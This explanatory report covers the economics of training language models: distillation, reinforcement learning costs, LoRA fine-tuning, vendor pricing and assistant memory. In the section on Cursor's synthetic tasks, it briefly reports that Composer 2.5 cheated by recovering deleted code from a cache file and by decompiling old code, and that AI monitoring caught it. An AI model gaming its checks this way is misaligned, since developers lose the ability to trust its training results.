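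An improvement to a shared model also reaches all its users. With 100 million users, one dollar from each would more than double the example model's research budget. A dollar spent training on one person's conversations pays only for that person's training, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of users. Personal training is worth the money only if it improves a user's answers more than spending the same amount per user on general research would.

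Different versions of a model are still possible, but they have to start from a shared model and add little to its cost.

### Whether followers pay less

A company that copies what has already worked can skip many failed experiments. It can read publications, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or simply learn that something is possible. It can also use distillation, which means sending many requests to a stronger model and training its own model to produce similar answers.

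Distillation is cheap compared with research. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude through distillation. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be 26 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million, the follower would pay about $500,000 for them, and training the example model on them once would cost about $15,000. But that is less than 0.2% as many tokens as the example model's pretraining text contains. A follower can use them to train a model to answer like a good assistant or work through a problem, but it still has to pretrain a model with enough knowledge to benefit from them.

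Denain and Wu argue that if followers can skip experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their research compute than of a leader's. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is barely above OpenAI's 9.6%, even though Z.ai may have used distillation too. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight because a model can also pick up the name from AI-written text on the web. Z.ai's true share may be even lower, because its research figure covers only computing bought from other companies, not its own hardware.

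The evidence from MiniMax for the prediction is also weak. Without the Hailuo video models, its share drops to 12.2% (range 6.4 to 23.5%). That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training runs but could not remove the research behind them. So the true figure for MiniMax's other models could be close to Z.ai's or well above it.

The ratio is also a poor test of whether followers pay less. A company that copies a more efficient design saves on both the final run and experiments, so its ratio may not change. In absolute terms, both followers spent far less. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost 35 times as much as MiniMax's and 23 times as much as Z.ai's over roughly the following year. But OpenAI was developing models at the frontier and the other two were behind it, so these figures don't show what a follower would pay to reach the same level.

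Followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch's capabilities index. Followers probably pay much less for a given ability, as DeepSeek-V3's cost relative to GPT-4's also suggests, although part of that saving comes from general progress in chips and methods. But four months is a long delay when a leader earns most of its revenue from models released in the past six months.

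## How reinforcement learning made post-training expensive

At the end of 2024, post-training could still be a tiny part of a final training run, as it was for DeepSeek-V3, where it took only 0.2% of the GPU-hours. Its share has since become much larger, mainly because of reinforcement learning. For at least one recent model, training after the original pretraining took most of the compute.

### One round of the loop

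Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the loop in unusual detail, for a model with 35 billion active parameters. One round goes like this:

1. The program picks a task with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming problem with tests.
2. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. If none of the 16 succeeds, or more than 12 do, the program drops the task.
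3. Otherwise, the model writes a full set of 128 attempts, each up to 128,000 tokens long.
4. A checker scores every attempt. Mathematics software compares the answer with the known one, a second model judges it, or the program runs the tests.
5. The program compares each score with the average of the set. It shifts the weights so that the tokens of above-average attempts become more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.
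6. After every five such shifts, the program copies the new weights to the chips that write the attempts.

If 32 of the 128 attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The difference applies to every token in the attempt, including the unnecessary steps in a successful one. If all the attempts succeeded or all failed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The trial with 16 attempts avoids most of this waste.

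Many requests have no single right answer. For these, developers often use a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

### Where the chip time goes

Suppose the example model attempts each of 100,000 tasks 100 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. It writes 100 billion tokens in total, then trains on them. The table uses an assumed 10% utilization for writing.

| Step | FLOP | Utilization | GPU-hours | Cost |
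|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts | 1.4 × 10²² | 10% | 39,000 | $79,000 |
| Training on them | 4.2 × 10²² | 40% | 29,000 | $59,000 |
| Total | 5.6 × 10²² | 23% | 69,000 | $138,000 |

Writing the attempts takes a quarter of the arithmetic but more than half of the money. It uses chips inefficiently because they have to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. A chip can write many attempts at once and share each fetch among them, but each attempt also needs memory for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess what it has already written. With attempts of up to 128,000 tokens, this cache was Microsoft's main bottleneck. In this example, a dollar buys about 40% fewer operations than in pretraining. At the 5 to 20% utilization that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning as a whole, it would buy between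 an eighth and a half as many as in pretraining.

In practice, writing takes an even larger share. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, and 4,096 of them, or 84%, only wrote attempts. Discarded attempts probably explain part of this. If the example's developer threw away two of every three attempts, the model would write 300 billion tokens to train on 100 billion. Writing would then take 80% of the chip time, and the total cost would rise to $295,000.

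Even $295,000 is small compared with the $9 million for pretraining, but each factor in the multiplication can grow. With ten times as many tasks and attempts four times as long, the run in the table would cost $5.5 million. Attention would add more than a third to the arithmetic for attempts of that length.

### From $200,000 to pretraining scale

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its reasoning model R1, shows how cheap reinforcement learning still was at the start of 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage took 100,000 H800 GPU-hours. At the rent of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that is $200,000. The stage used 3.75% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, and a smaller share of the FLOP if utilization was lower than in pretraining. The $200,000 excludes the $5.6 million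 for V3, on which DeepSeek built R1-Zero, and the cost of the further stages that produced R1.

Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* puts xAI's increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 at ten times. xAI's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), described reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

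It is unclear what "pretraining scale" means in FLOP. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole model. It also cites a report that reinforcement learning used roughly as much compute as pretraining. Both can be true if the report refers to chip time. If each stage took half of the GPU-hours and reinforcement learning ran at a quarter of pretraining's utilization, it would account for a fifth of the FLOP. In that case, about $245 million of the estimated $490 million went on reinforcement learning, over a thousand times as much as for R1-Zero. This interpretation is a guess, but even a fifth of the money would be $98 million.

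Microsoft pretrained its 2026 model on about 8,000 chips, and its largest reinforcement learning job used 60% as many. In one day, that job used 117,000 chip-hours, more than R1-Zero's entire run, and its chips were much faster.

### Predicting the gain

Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the pretraining scaling laws in reinforcement learning, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of them used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems, of which 1,000 served only for testing. The share of correct answers on the test problems followed this curve:

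R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before training, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and then levels off. With B at 2, close to the value for the team's best method, the model makes 50% of the possible gain by M, 80% by 2M and 94% by 4M. After that, more compute adds little unless the developer changes something that raises the ceiling.

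The team combined the methods that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the scores in the second half closely matched the forecast. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to the 45,000 GPU-hour mark.

This is a weaker forecast than pretraining laws give. Those predict a large model's performance from much smaller models, while the ScaleRL curve predicted the later part of a run from the earlier part of the same run, on the same kind of problem. It can still save a lot of money, because some methods that looked better on small budgets turned out to have lower ceilings. In one comparison, changing only the last layer's calculations to higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other choices, such as the order of the tasks, mostly affected how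 fast the model approached its ceiling.

The larger base model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so spending more on pretraining can reduce the cost of reinforcement learning.

### Tasks, checkers and attempts that take hours

Pretraining text mostly exists already, but developers have to make the tasks and checkers for reinforcement learning, which uses compute before the training loop starts. For mathematics and science, Microsoft processed millions of documents into more than 5 million problems. Its programs extracted questions and answers from textbooks, forums and competition archives, and rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model couldn't guess. Models of four strengths then tried each problem several times to measure how hard it was. If the strongest model usually failed, a judge model compared that model's most common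 answer with the official one, and the pipeline dropped the problem if the official answer looked wrong.

Programming tasks also need a computer for each attempt. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company that makes the code editor Cursor, describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. Each machine can run a full development environment, including a browser. If a machine costs 10 cents an hour and an attempt takes five hours, a task with 128 attempts would cost $64 in machine time. 100,000 of these tasks would cost $6.4 million, far more than the chips in the example above.

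Long attempts also slow down learning. If every round had to wait five hours for its attempts, 1,000 rounds would take seven months. Developers therefore let the model keep writing while the training chips update the weights, but then a long attempt comes partly or wholly from an outdated version of the model. Microsoft discards attempts that are more than eight updates old. The longest attempts are usually at the hardest problems, so this rule tends to discard the ones a developer most wants to keep. Developers are moving toward longer attempts despite these problems. Cursor trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a longer reinforcement learning run with more weight on problems that take many hours.

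A task stops being useful for training once the model nearly always solves it, so developers need new ones. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. In one kind, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write it again so that the program's original tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering the details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file and once by decompiling old code. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools, which add to the cost of the run.

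The newest tasks are even harder to build. For Grok 4.5, Cursor and SpaceXAI wanted problems that even the best models fail at. Engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the environment. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Agents reduce labour costs, but part of the saving goes to inference. The range of tasks also keeps growing, and xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists knowledge work, web development and computer-aided design among them.

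### Cursor's models on an open base

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot confirmed this in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning in copies of its own product. It updated all the weights, not just an adapter.

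| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |

Cursor made these measurements. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K2.5 are higher on the two public tests, at 73.0% and 50.8%, which would leave almost no gain on SWE-bench Multilingual. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions. Specialised training should help most on the work it imitates, so the result is credible, but it is weak evidence of gains in other uses.

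Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), which describes the figure as a share of pretraining. If he meant a share of all training compute, Cursor's own training accounted for about three quarters. For Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, Cursor's product page *Composer* attributes 85% to the company's additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure includes continued pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower.

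These shares allow a rough estimate in dollars. Microsoft pretrained its model, which has nearly the same number of active parameters as Kimi K2.5, on 30 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many tokens for Kimi K2.5, pretraining would have cost about $8 million under the example's assumptions. Cursor's 85% would then come to $46 million if the shares refer to chip time, or about $180 million if they refer to FLOP and Cursor's chips ran at 10% utilization.

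Post-training, like pretraining, can therefore now require a lot of capital. Cursor probably spent several times as much on adapting the model as Moonshot spent on the final run for the base. But a company can now enter the market without pretraining anything, as long as another company keeps giving away good base models. It can also start small, since a run like R1-Zero's costs about as much as one engineer.

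An open base model and a large reinforcement learning run were enough for Cursor to build a competitive coding model, but it evidently did not expect them to be enough for the next one. It announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which gave Cursor access to what it called "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (Cursor, 2026).

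### How much a score can teach

Ord doubts that all this spending is worthwhile. He argued in October 2025 that Grok 4 did not seem to perform much better despite its 10²⁶ FLOP of post-training, and suggested that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient for frontier models.

Counting bits shows why it might be. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides this much information:

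bits per attempt = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides the most information, one bit per attempt, when half of the attempts succeed. At a success rate of 1%, it provides an average of 0.08 bits. In pretraining, every token provides information. The example model's predicted loss of 1.930 equals 2.8 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens of ordinary text contain about 28,000 bits that the model could not predict. A reinforcement learning attempt of the same length provides at most one bit, and it costs more to process because the model has to write it first. The problem gets worse as attempts get longer. Cursor's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Cursor calls the final reward a noisy signal of where something went wrong.

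But the bits differ in value, since most of the 28,000 concern incidental matters, such as which of two synonyms an author chose, while the single bit records whether the model's own method solved the problem. Developers can also get more than one bit out of an attempt. For example, when Composer 2.5 called a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This gives a training signal for each token at the point of the mistake.

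The measured gains also count against Ord's view, at least for programming. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2. Both use the same base model, so the gain must come from Cursor's training. If the shares of 75% and 85% are comparable, Cursor's own training used almost twice as much compute for the newer model. Better methods and tasks presumably helped too. Grok 4 is a less clear case, but xAI reported a score of 15.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, nearly double the best earlier score from a closed model. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that performance barely improved.

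Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds both rose throughout training. This counts against the objection that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, because then only the average should have risen. The model was also solving problems that it had previously failed even with repeated tries, though continued training on a fixed set of tasks may still reach a ceiling like the one in the ScaleRL experiments.

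Microsoft's scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute over thousands of steps, so each further gain of the same size took a multiple of the compute used for the one before. A developer can justify this when a hundred million customers share the improved model. One person's feedback gives a model much less to learn from. Someone who rates 20 answers a day as good or bad provides at most 7,300 bits in a year. If the same person writes 5,000 tokens in a day, that text contains about 14,000 bits at the example model's loss, so training on what people write looks more promising than training on their ratings.

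## Why fine-tuning is cheap, and what it can add

Fine-tuning costs little because it uses little text. Each token takes the same arithmetic as in pretraining, 6 FLOP per parameter, on the same chips at the same rent. But a company that adapts a model to its support tickets or its house style has millions of tokens to train on, not trillions. For the example model and 10 million tokens, about the length of 70 novels, the calculation is:

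- Compute: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- Chip time: 4.2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ = 3 GPU-hours
- Cost: 3 × $2 = $6

Pretraining uses 1.5 million times as many tokens and costs 1.5 million times as much.

A small amount of text can change how a model behaves. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, going through the roughly 750,000 tokens 15 times. The same training would cost about $7 on the example model. Fine-tuning turned the pretrained model into a usable assistant, and human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. The paper concludes that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to give.

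### What the $6 leaves out

The $6 covers one pass over the data on chips that are never idle, and it doesn't account for memory. To answer requests, the chips need to hold little more than the weights, which take 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training with Adam needs much more. For every weight, the program usually also stores the latest correction (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages of past corrections (8 bytes). The precise copy is needed because many changes to the weights are so small that rounding would erase them. With the weight itself, that comes to 16 bytes per weight, so the example model needs 1,120 gigabytes, the whole memory of 14 H100s. Cloud companies usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so the job needs 16. They would finish three GPU-hours of work in 11 minutes, and loading the model might well take longer than training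 it.

Most of the cost of a real project is people's time. The working times and the wage of $40 an hour in this budget are assumptions:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 passes over 10 million tokens | $18 |
| Trial runs with other settings | 10 runs of 3 passes | $180 |
| Loading and set-up | 16 chips for half an hour before each of 11 runs | $176 |
| Checking the examples | 10,000 examples, 3 minutes each | $20,000 |
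| Reading test answers | 1,000 answers, 2 minutes each | $1,300 |

Chips account for less than 2% of the total cost of about $21,700. The total is much lower when the text already exists in a usable form, as a person's letters do.

### Training a small addition to the model

Most fine-tuning avoids the memory problem with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method from 2021. It leaves every weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

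W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank r sets how thin the two matrices are, and α is a constant that scales the correction. In the example model, some of the largest matrices turn 8,192 numbers into 28,672, so each has 235 million weights. At rank 16, A condenses the 8,192 numbers into 16, and B expands those 16 into 28,672, which the program adds to the output of W. Together, A and B have 16 × (8,192 + 28,672) ≈ 590,000 weights, about 1/400 as many as W. Because B starts as all zeros, training begins from the unchanged model. The drawback is that the correction to each matrix can only combine 16 patterns, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight separately.

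Each layer of the example model has seven weight matrices, and their inputs and outputs add up to 161,792. For all 80 layers:

adapter parameters = 16 × 161,792 × 80 = 207 million

That is 0.3% of the model. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 0.4 gigabytes, about as much as a short video.

Training only the adapters reduces the arithmetic much less than it reduces the number of trained weights. Every token still has to pass through all of W. On the way back, the program doesn't have to calculate how to change W, because W stays fixed, but it still has to carry the error down through W to reach the adapters in the lower layers. Training therefore takes 4 FLOP per original weight instead of 6, plus 6 per adapter weight, or 281 billion operations per token instead of 420 billion. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Thinking Machines, a start-up that sells fine-tuning, derives the same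 saving of just under a third. Memory use falls by far more, because only the 207 million adapter weights need corrections, precise copies and running averages.

QLoRA, which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2023, also shrinks W. It stores each fixed weight in 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. To limit the rounding error, it divides the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, and spaces the 16 values more closely near zero, where most weights lie. Before each multiplication, it converts the weights it needs back to 16 bits. The adapter stays at 16 bits, and because it trains on top of the rounded weights, it can learn to correct some of the rounding error. QLoRA makes the example model small enough for a single H100, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic, and the conversions add a little work.

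| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | 140 GB | 140 GB | about 35 GB |
| Other training memory | 980 GB | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| H100s needed to hold this | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| FLOP per token | 420 billion | 281 billion | 281 billion |
| Chip cost, 10 million tokens | $6 | $4 | slightly over $4 |

The memory figures leave out the intermediate results that the program keeps for the backward pass. These take more memory when the program processes longer texts or more texts at once, so a LoRA job may need a third or fourth chip.

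Prices seem to reflect the difference in memory. In May 2026, the cloud company Together AI charged $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters and $1.20 for full fine-tuning, according to CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*. Full fine-tuning takes 1.5 times the arithmetic but cost 2.5 times as much, probably because it uses more chips.

### How much an adapter can learn

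Early comparisons suggested that LoRA's savings came with lower quality. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics. At the ranks that most people used, models trained with LoRA learned clearly less than fully fine-tuned ones, but they also lost less of their other abilities.

Thinking Machines investigated when the gap disappears. It trained Llama and Qwen models on an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. For each combination, it searched for the best learning rate, which sets how far the weights shift at each step. At high ranks, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it followed that curve at first but then fell more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks.

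LoRA also had to cover the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, to match full fine-tuning. The original LoRA work had recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many projects did so. In the tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million.

The adapter also needs enough room to store what the model can learn from the data. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. By that measure, the example's rank-16 adapter can hold 414 million bits. Memorizing a text completely takes at most as many bits as the model's total loss on it, which Thinking Machines puts at around 1 bit per token for typical datasets. The scaling law used earlier gives 2.8 bits per token for the example model. At these rates, the adapter has room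 for 150 to 410 million tokens, and 10 million tokens would fill at most 7% of it. This estimate describes how much fits after very long training, not how quickly the model learns it.

This helps to explain the earlier result, because some of the datasets Biderman's team used had billions of tokens, many times what such an adapter can hold. Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA falls behind on data of that size. In some of its tests, using a large batch of text at each step also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. Both methods did best with small batches, so this mainly affects developers who spread a job over many chips to finish quickly.

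Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the result because its customers train LoRA adapters. But mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication on a 4-billion-parameter model, also found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when there is little data. The supervised tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how useful their answers were. Most of the detailed comparisons used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the evidence for very large models is weaker.

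In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, where each correction is a single pattern. Thinking Machines had expected this because a score provides so little information. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems. At one bit per attempt, it could learn no more than 320,000 bits, while its rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights. A larger experiment with harder problems gave the same result, and the models with adapters also learned to check their work and backtrack after a mistake. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from 5.3 million attempts.

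LoRA would save less money there than in ordinary fine-tuning. In the earlier example of a $138,000 run, it would cut the cost of the training step by a third but not the cost of writing the attempts, so the total would fall by about 14%.

### Style, narrow tasks and new knowledge

Fine-tuning works best when the model already has the ability and only needs to use it in a particular way. Google Cloud recommends it for fixed output formats, classification, role-playing, and teaching a model when to be brief. One of its examples is a chat summary that replaces the speakers' names with numbered labels, which is hard to describe in instructions but easy to show in examples. A developer who posted an *Allowlist request* on Google's forum wanted to tune a small Gemini model for live interviews because they could not improve its style and decisions any further with instructions. This is vendor advice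 and one user's plan, but it agrees with what LIMA found.

New facts are harder to teach. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model to answer factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, it became more likely to answer other questions incorrectly. A plausible reason is that this training rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for, and that it then does the same on other subjects.

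If a simple fact takes 50 bits, a rank-16 adapter on the example model could in principle hold 8 million of them, so lack of room is not the reason. A few passes over a sentence don't reliably fix it in the weights, while more passes can harm what the model knew before. *Data Efficient Adaptation in Large Language Models via Continuous Low-Rank Fine-Tuning* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant of LoRA designed to reduce such forgetting, which beat the methods it was compared with on 15 datasets. The paper mainly concerns models that are updated repeatedly.

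There is little reason to expect a $6 fine-tuning job to improve a model's abilities broadly. Its ten million tokens contain at most 28 million bits that are new to the example model, and many of those are incidental. Cursor used far more training to achieve its large gains in programming.

Fine-tuning can even make a model reason less. A company's examples usually contain only finished answers, without the reasoning that current models write first. Google Cloud warns that a tuned model learns to leave out thinking, and advises customers to turn thinking off or set it to its lowest level. Skipping the reasoning makes a simple classification task cheaper, but the savings aren't worth it for problems that need reasoning.

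### What customers can buy

A customer who doesn't want to manage chips can upload examples to a service that trains the model and charges per token. Together AI multiplies the size of the training set by the number of passes and then adds the text used for testing, according to its *Pricing* guide. These are prices from the autumn of 2026, from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing*:

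| Model | Active parameters | Seller | Per million training tokens | 10 million tokens, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Thinking Machines | $0.44 | $4.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | Thinking Machines | $0.74 | $7.40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Thinking Machines | $4.10 | $41 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | Thinking Machines | $5.61 | $56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | Thinking Machines | $32 | $320 |
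| GPT-4.1 mini | not public | OpenAI | $5 | $50 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | OpenAI | $25 | $250 |

For the models with known sizes, the price is 10 to 54 times the cost of the arithmetic alone, under the example's assumptions. Part of the difference is profit and spare capacity, but small jobs also use chips inefficiently. According to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a post on the cloud provider Beam's blog, training a small model through Thinking Machines costs two to four times as much as training it on rented chips. For Qwen3-8B, that would imply that customers who rent chips at $2 an hour get around 8 to 18% utilization, not 40%.

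Training on longer texts also costs more. Thinking Machines charges $4.84 per million tokens to train Kimi K2.6 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and $15.40 for texts of up to 128,000. OpenAI charges $100 an hour for reinforcement learning on its small reasoning model o4-mini, plus the cost of tokens for any model that grades the answers.

Using the tuned model may also cost extra. OpenAI charges 50% more for a tuned GPT-4.1 than for the ordinary one. Google Cloud mentions shorter requests as a reason to tune, because the customer no longer has to include examples each time, but this doesn't always save money. Suppose each request to GPT-4.1 contains 2,000 tokens of examples and a 500-token question, and the answer takes 200 tokens. Each request costs 0.66 cents with the ordinary model and 0.39 cents with a tuned one that doesn't need the examples, so a $250 training job would pay for itself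 after about 93,000 requests. But OpenAI gives a 75% discount on text that it has recently processed for the same customer. If the examples qualify, a request to the ordinary model costs only 0.36 cents, which is less than with the tuned one.

Customers can't fine-tune most of the leading closed models at any listed price. OpenAI lists no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model for fine-tuning, and it is shutting the service down. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, began offering restricted access to reinforcement learning on GPT-5 in May 2026.

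AWS's guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, Amazon withdrew the model from most regions in September 2026 and scheduled its withdrawal from the rest for November. That probably leaves no Claude model that customers can tune. Google seems more open to tuning, since the aggregator streamingmeme reported that Google had introduced it for the Gemini 3.5 family.

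The choice among open-weight models is much wider. In March 2026, Amazon added 12 of them to a service that handles both supervised and reinforcement training (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*). Thinking Machines released its own open-weight model, Inkling, in July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was focusing on customization instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The largest model on Thinking Machines' price list, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a customer who wants to change the weights usually has to start with a somewhat weaker model.

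### When the base model changes

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Its matrices adjust particular weights, and a new model has different weights and often different layer sizes. When the seller retires the base model, the tuned version becomes unavailable too.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including all tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 just before the 6 January deadline can use the result for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement but doesn't offer fine-tuning for it. Microsoft, however, plans to keep tuned versions of both older models running for its customers until October 2027. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer described the same problem at Google. The developer's product ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut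 down on 17 June 2026, and no newer Gemini model could be tuned yet.

Open weights reduce this risk. Thinking Machines stopped offering the 70-billion-parameter Llama models in June 2026, but Amazon's guide still listed two of them in July. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the adapter can also run them on rented chips.

A tuned model may lose its advantage even if it keeps running, because a newer general model may do the same task better without tuning. The customer then has to decide whether to tune the new model too. In the budget above, repeating the training, the trial runs and the reading of test answers would cost about $1,700, but the customer would reuse the $20,000 worth of checked examples.

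## Remembering a user without changing the model

The most widely used assistants don't have this problem with retired models, because they adapt to a user without changing any weights. Everyone's requests go to the same model, and a program adds text about the user to the context window. When the developer releases a new model, the same text works with it. A user can also take the text to a competitor. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes how to import memories from another assistant. The user pastes a prompt from Google into the other assistant, then copies the resulting summary of their preferences into Gemini.

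### Instructions, notes, summaries and files

Custom instructions are the simplest kind of memory. The user writes them once, and the program adds them to every conversation. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters on a free account and 5,000 on a paid one, according to *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026). Even the longer limit is only about 1,300 tokens.

The assistant can also write notes itself. ChatGPT has done this since April 2024, but at first it usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT forgot whatever it had not written down, and old notes became wrong. For example, a user could still get restaurant tips for Singapore long after coming home.

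OpenAI's answer was a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that keeps rewriting a summary based on many conversations. The process began in 2025 as a supplement to the notes, and a version released in June 2026 can work without them. After the Singapore trip, the process changes the summary to say that the user went there.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude used to combine all of a user's conversations into one summary every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that system. For everyone else, Claude now saves notes during the conversation, in short files sorted by topic. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can read, edit or delete each file. Keeping a fact in its own file makes it less likely to be lost in a rewrite, though a single summary is easier to keep current.

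A fourth method, retrieval, leaves old conversations unchanged and searches them when needed. Typically, a program splits them into passages, and a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The program does the same with the new question and copies the closest passages into the context window. Claude offers this kind of search on paid plans and shows the user each search, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT combines several methods and can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* notes that it doesn't search the history for every response.

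Google has an advantage because many users already keep their email and photos with it. In January 2026, it began letting US users connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). According to Android Authority (2026), Gemini picks out the most relevant items instead of reading everything. In November, Google added a page where users can see and correct what Gemini remembers about them. The page is officially for adults in the US with a paid plan, but Keverenge reported that it also worked on a free account outside the US (2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

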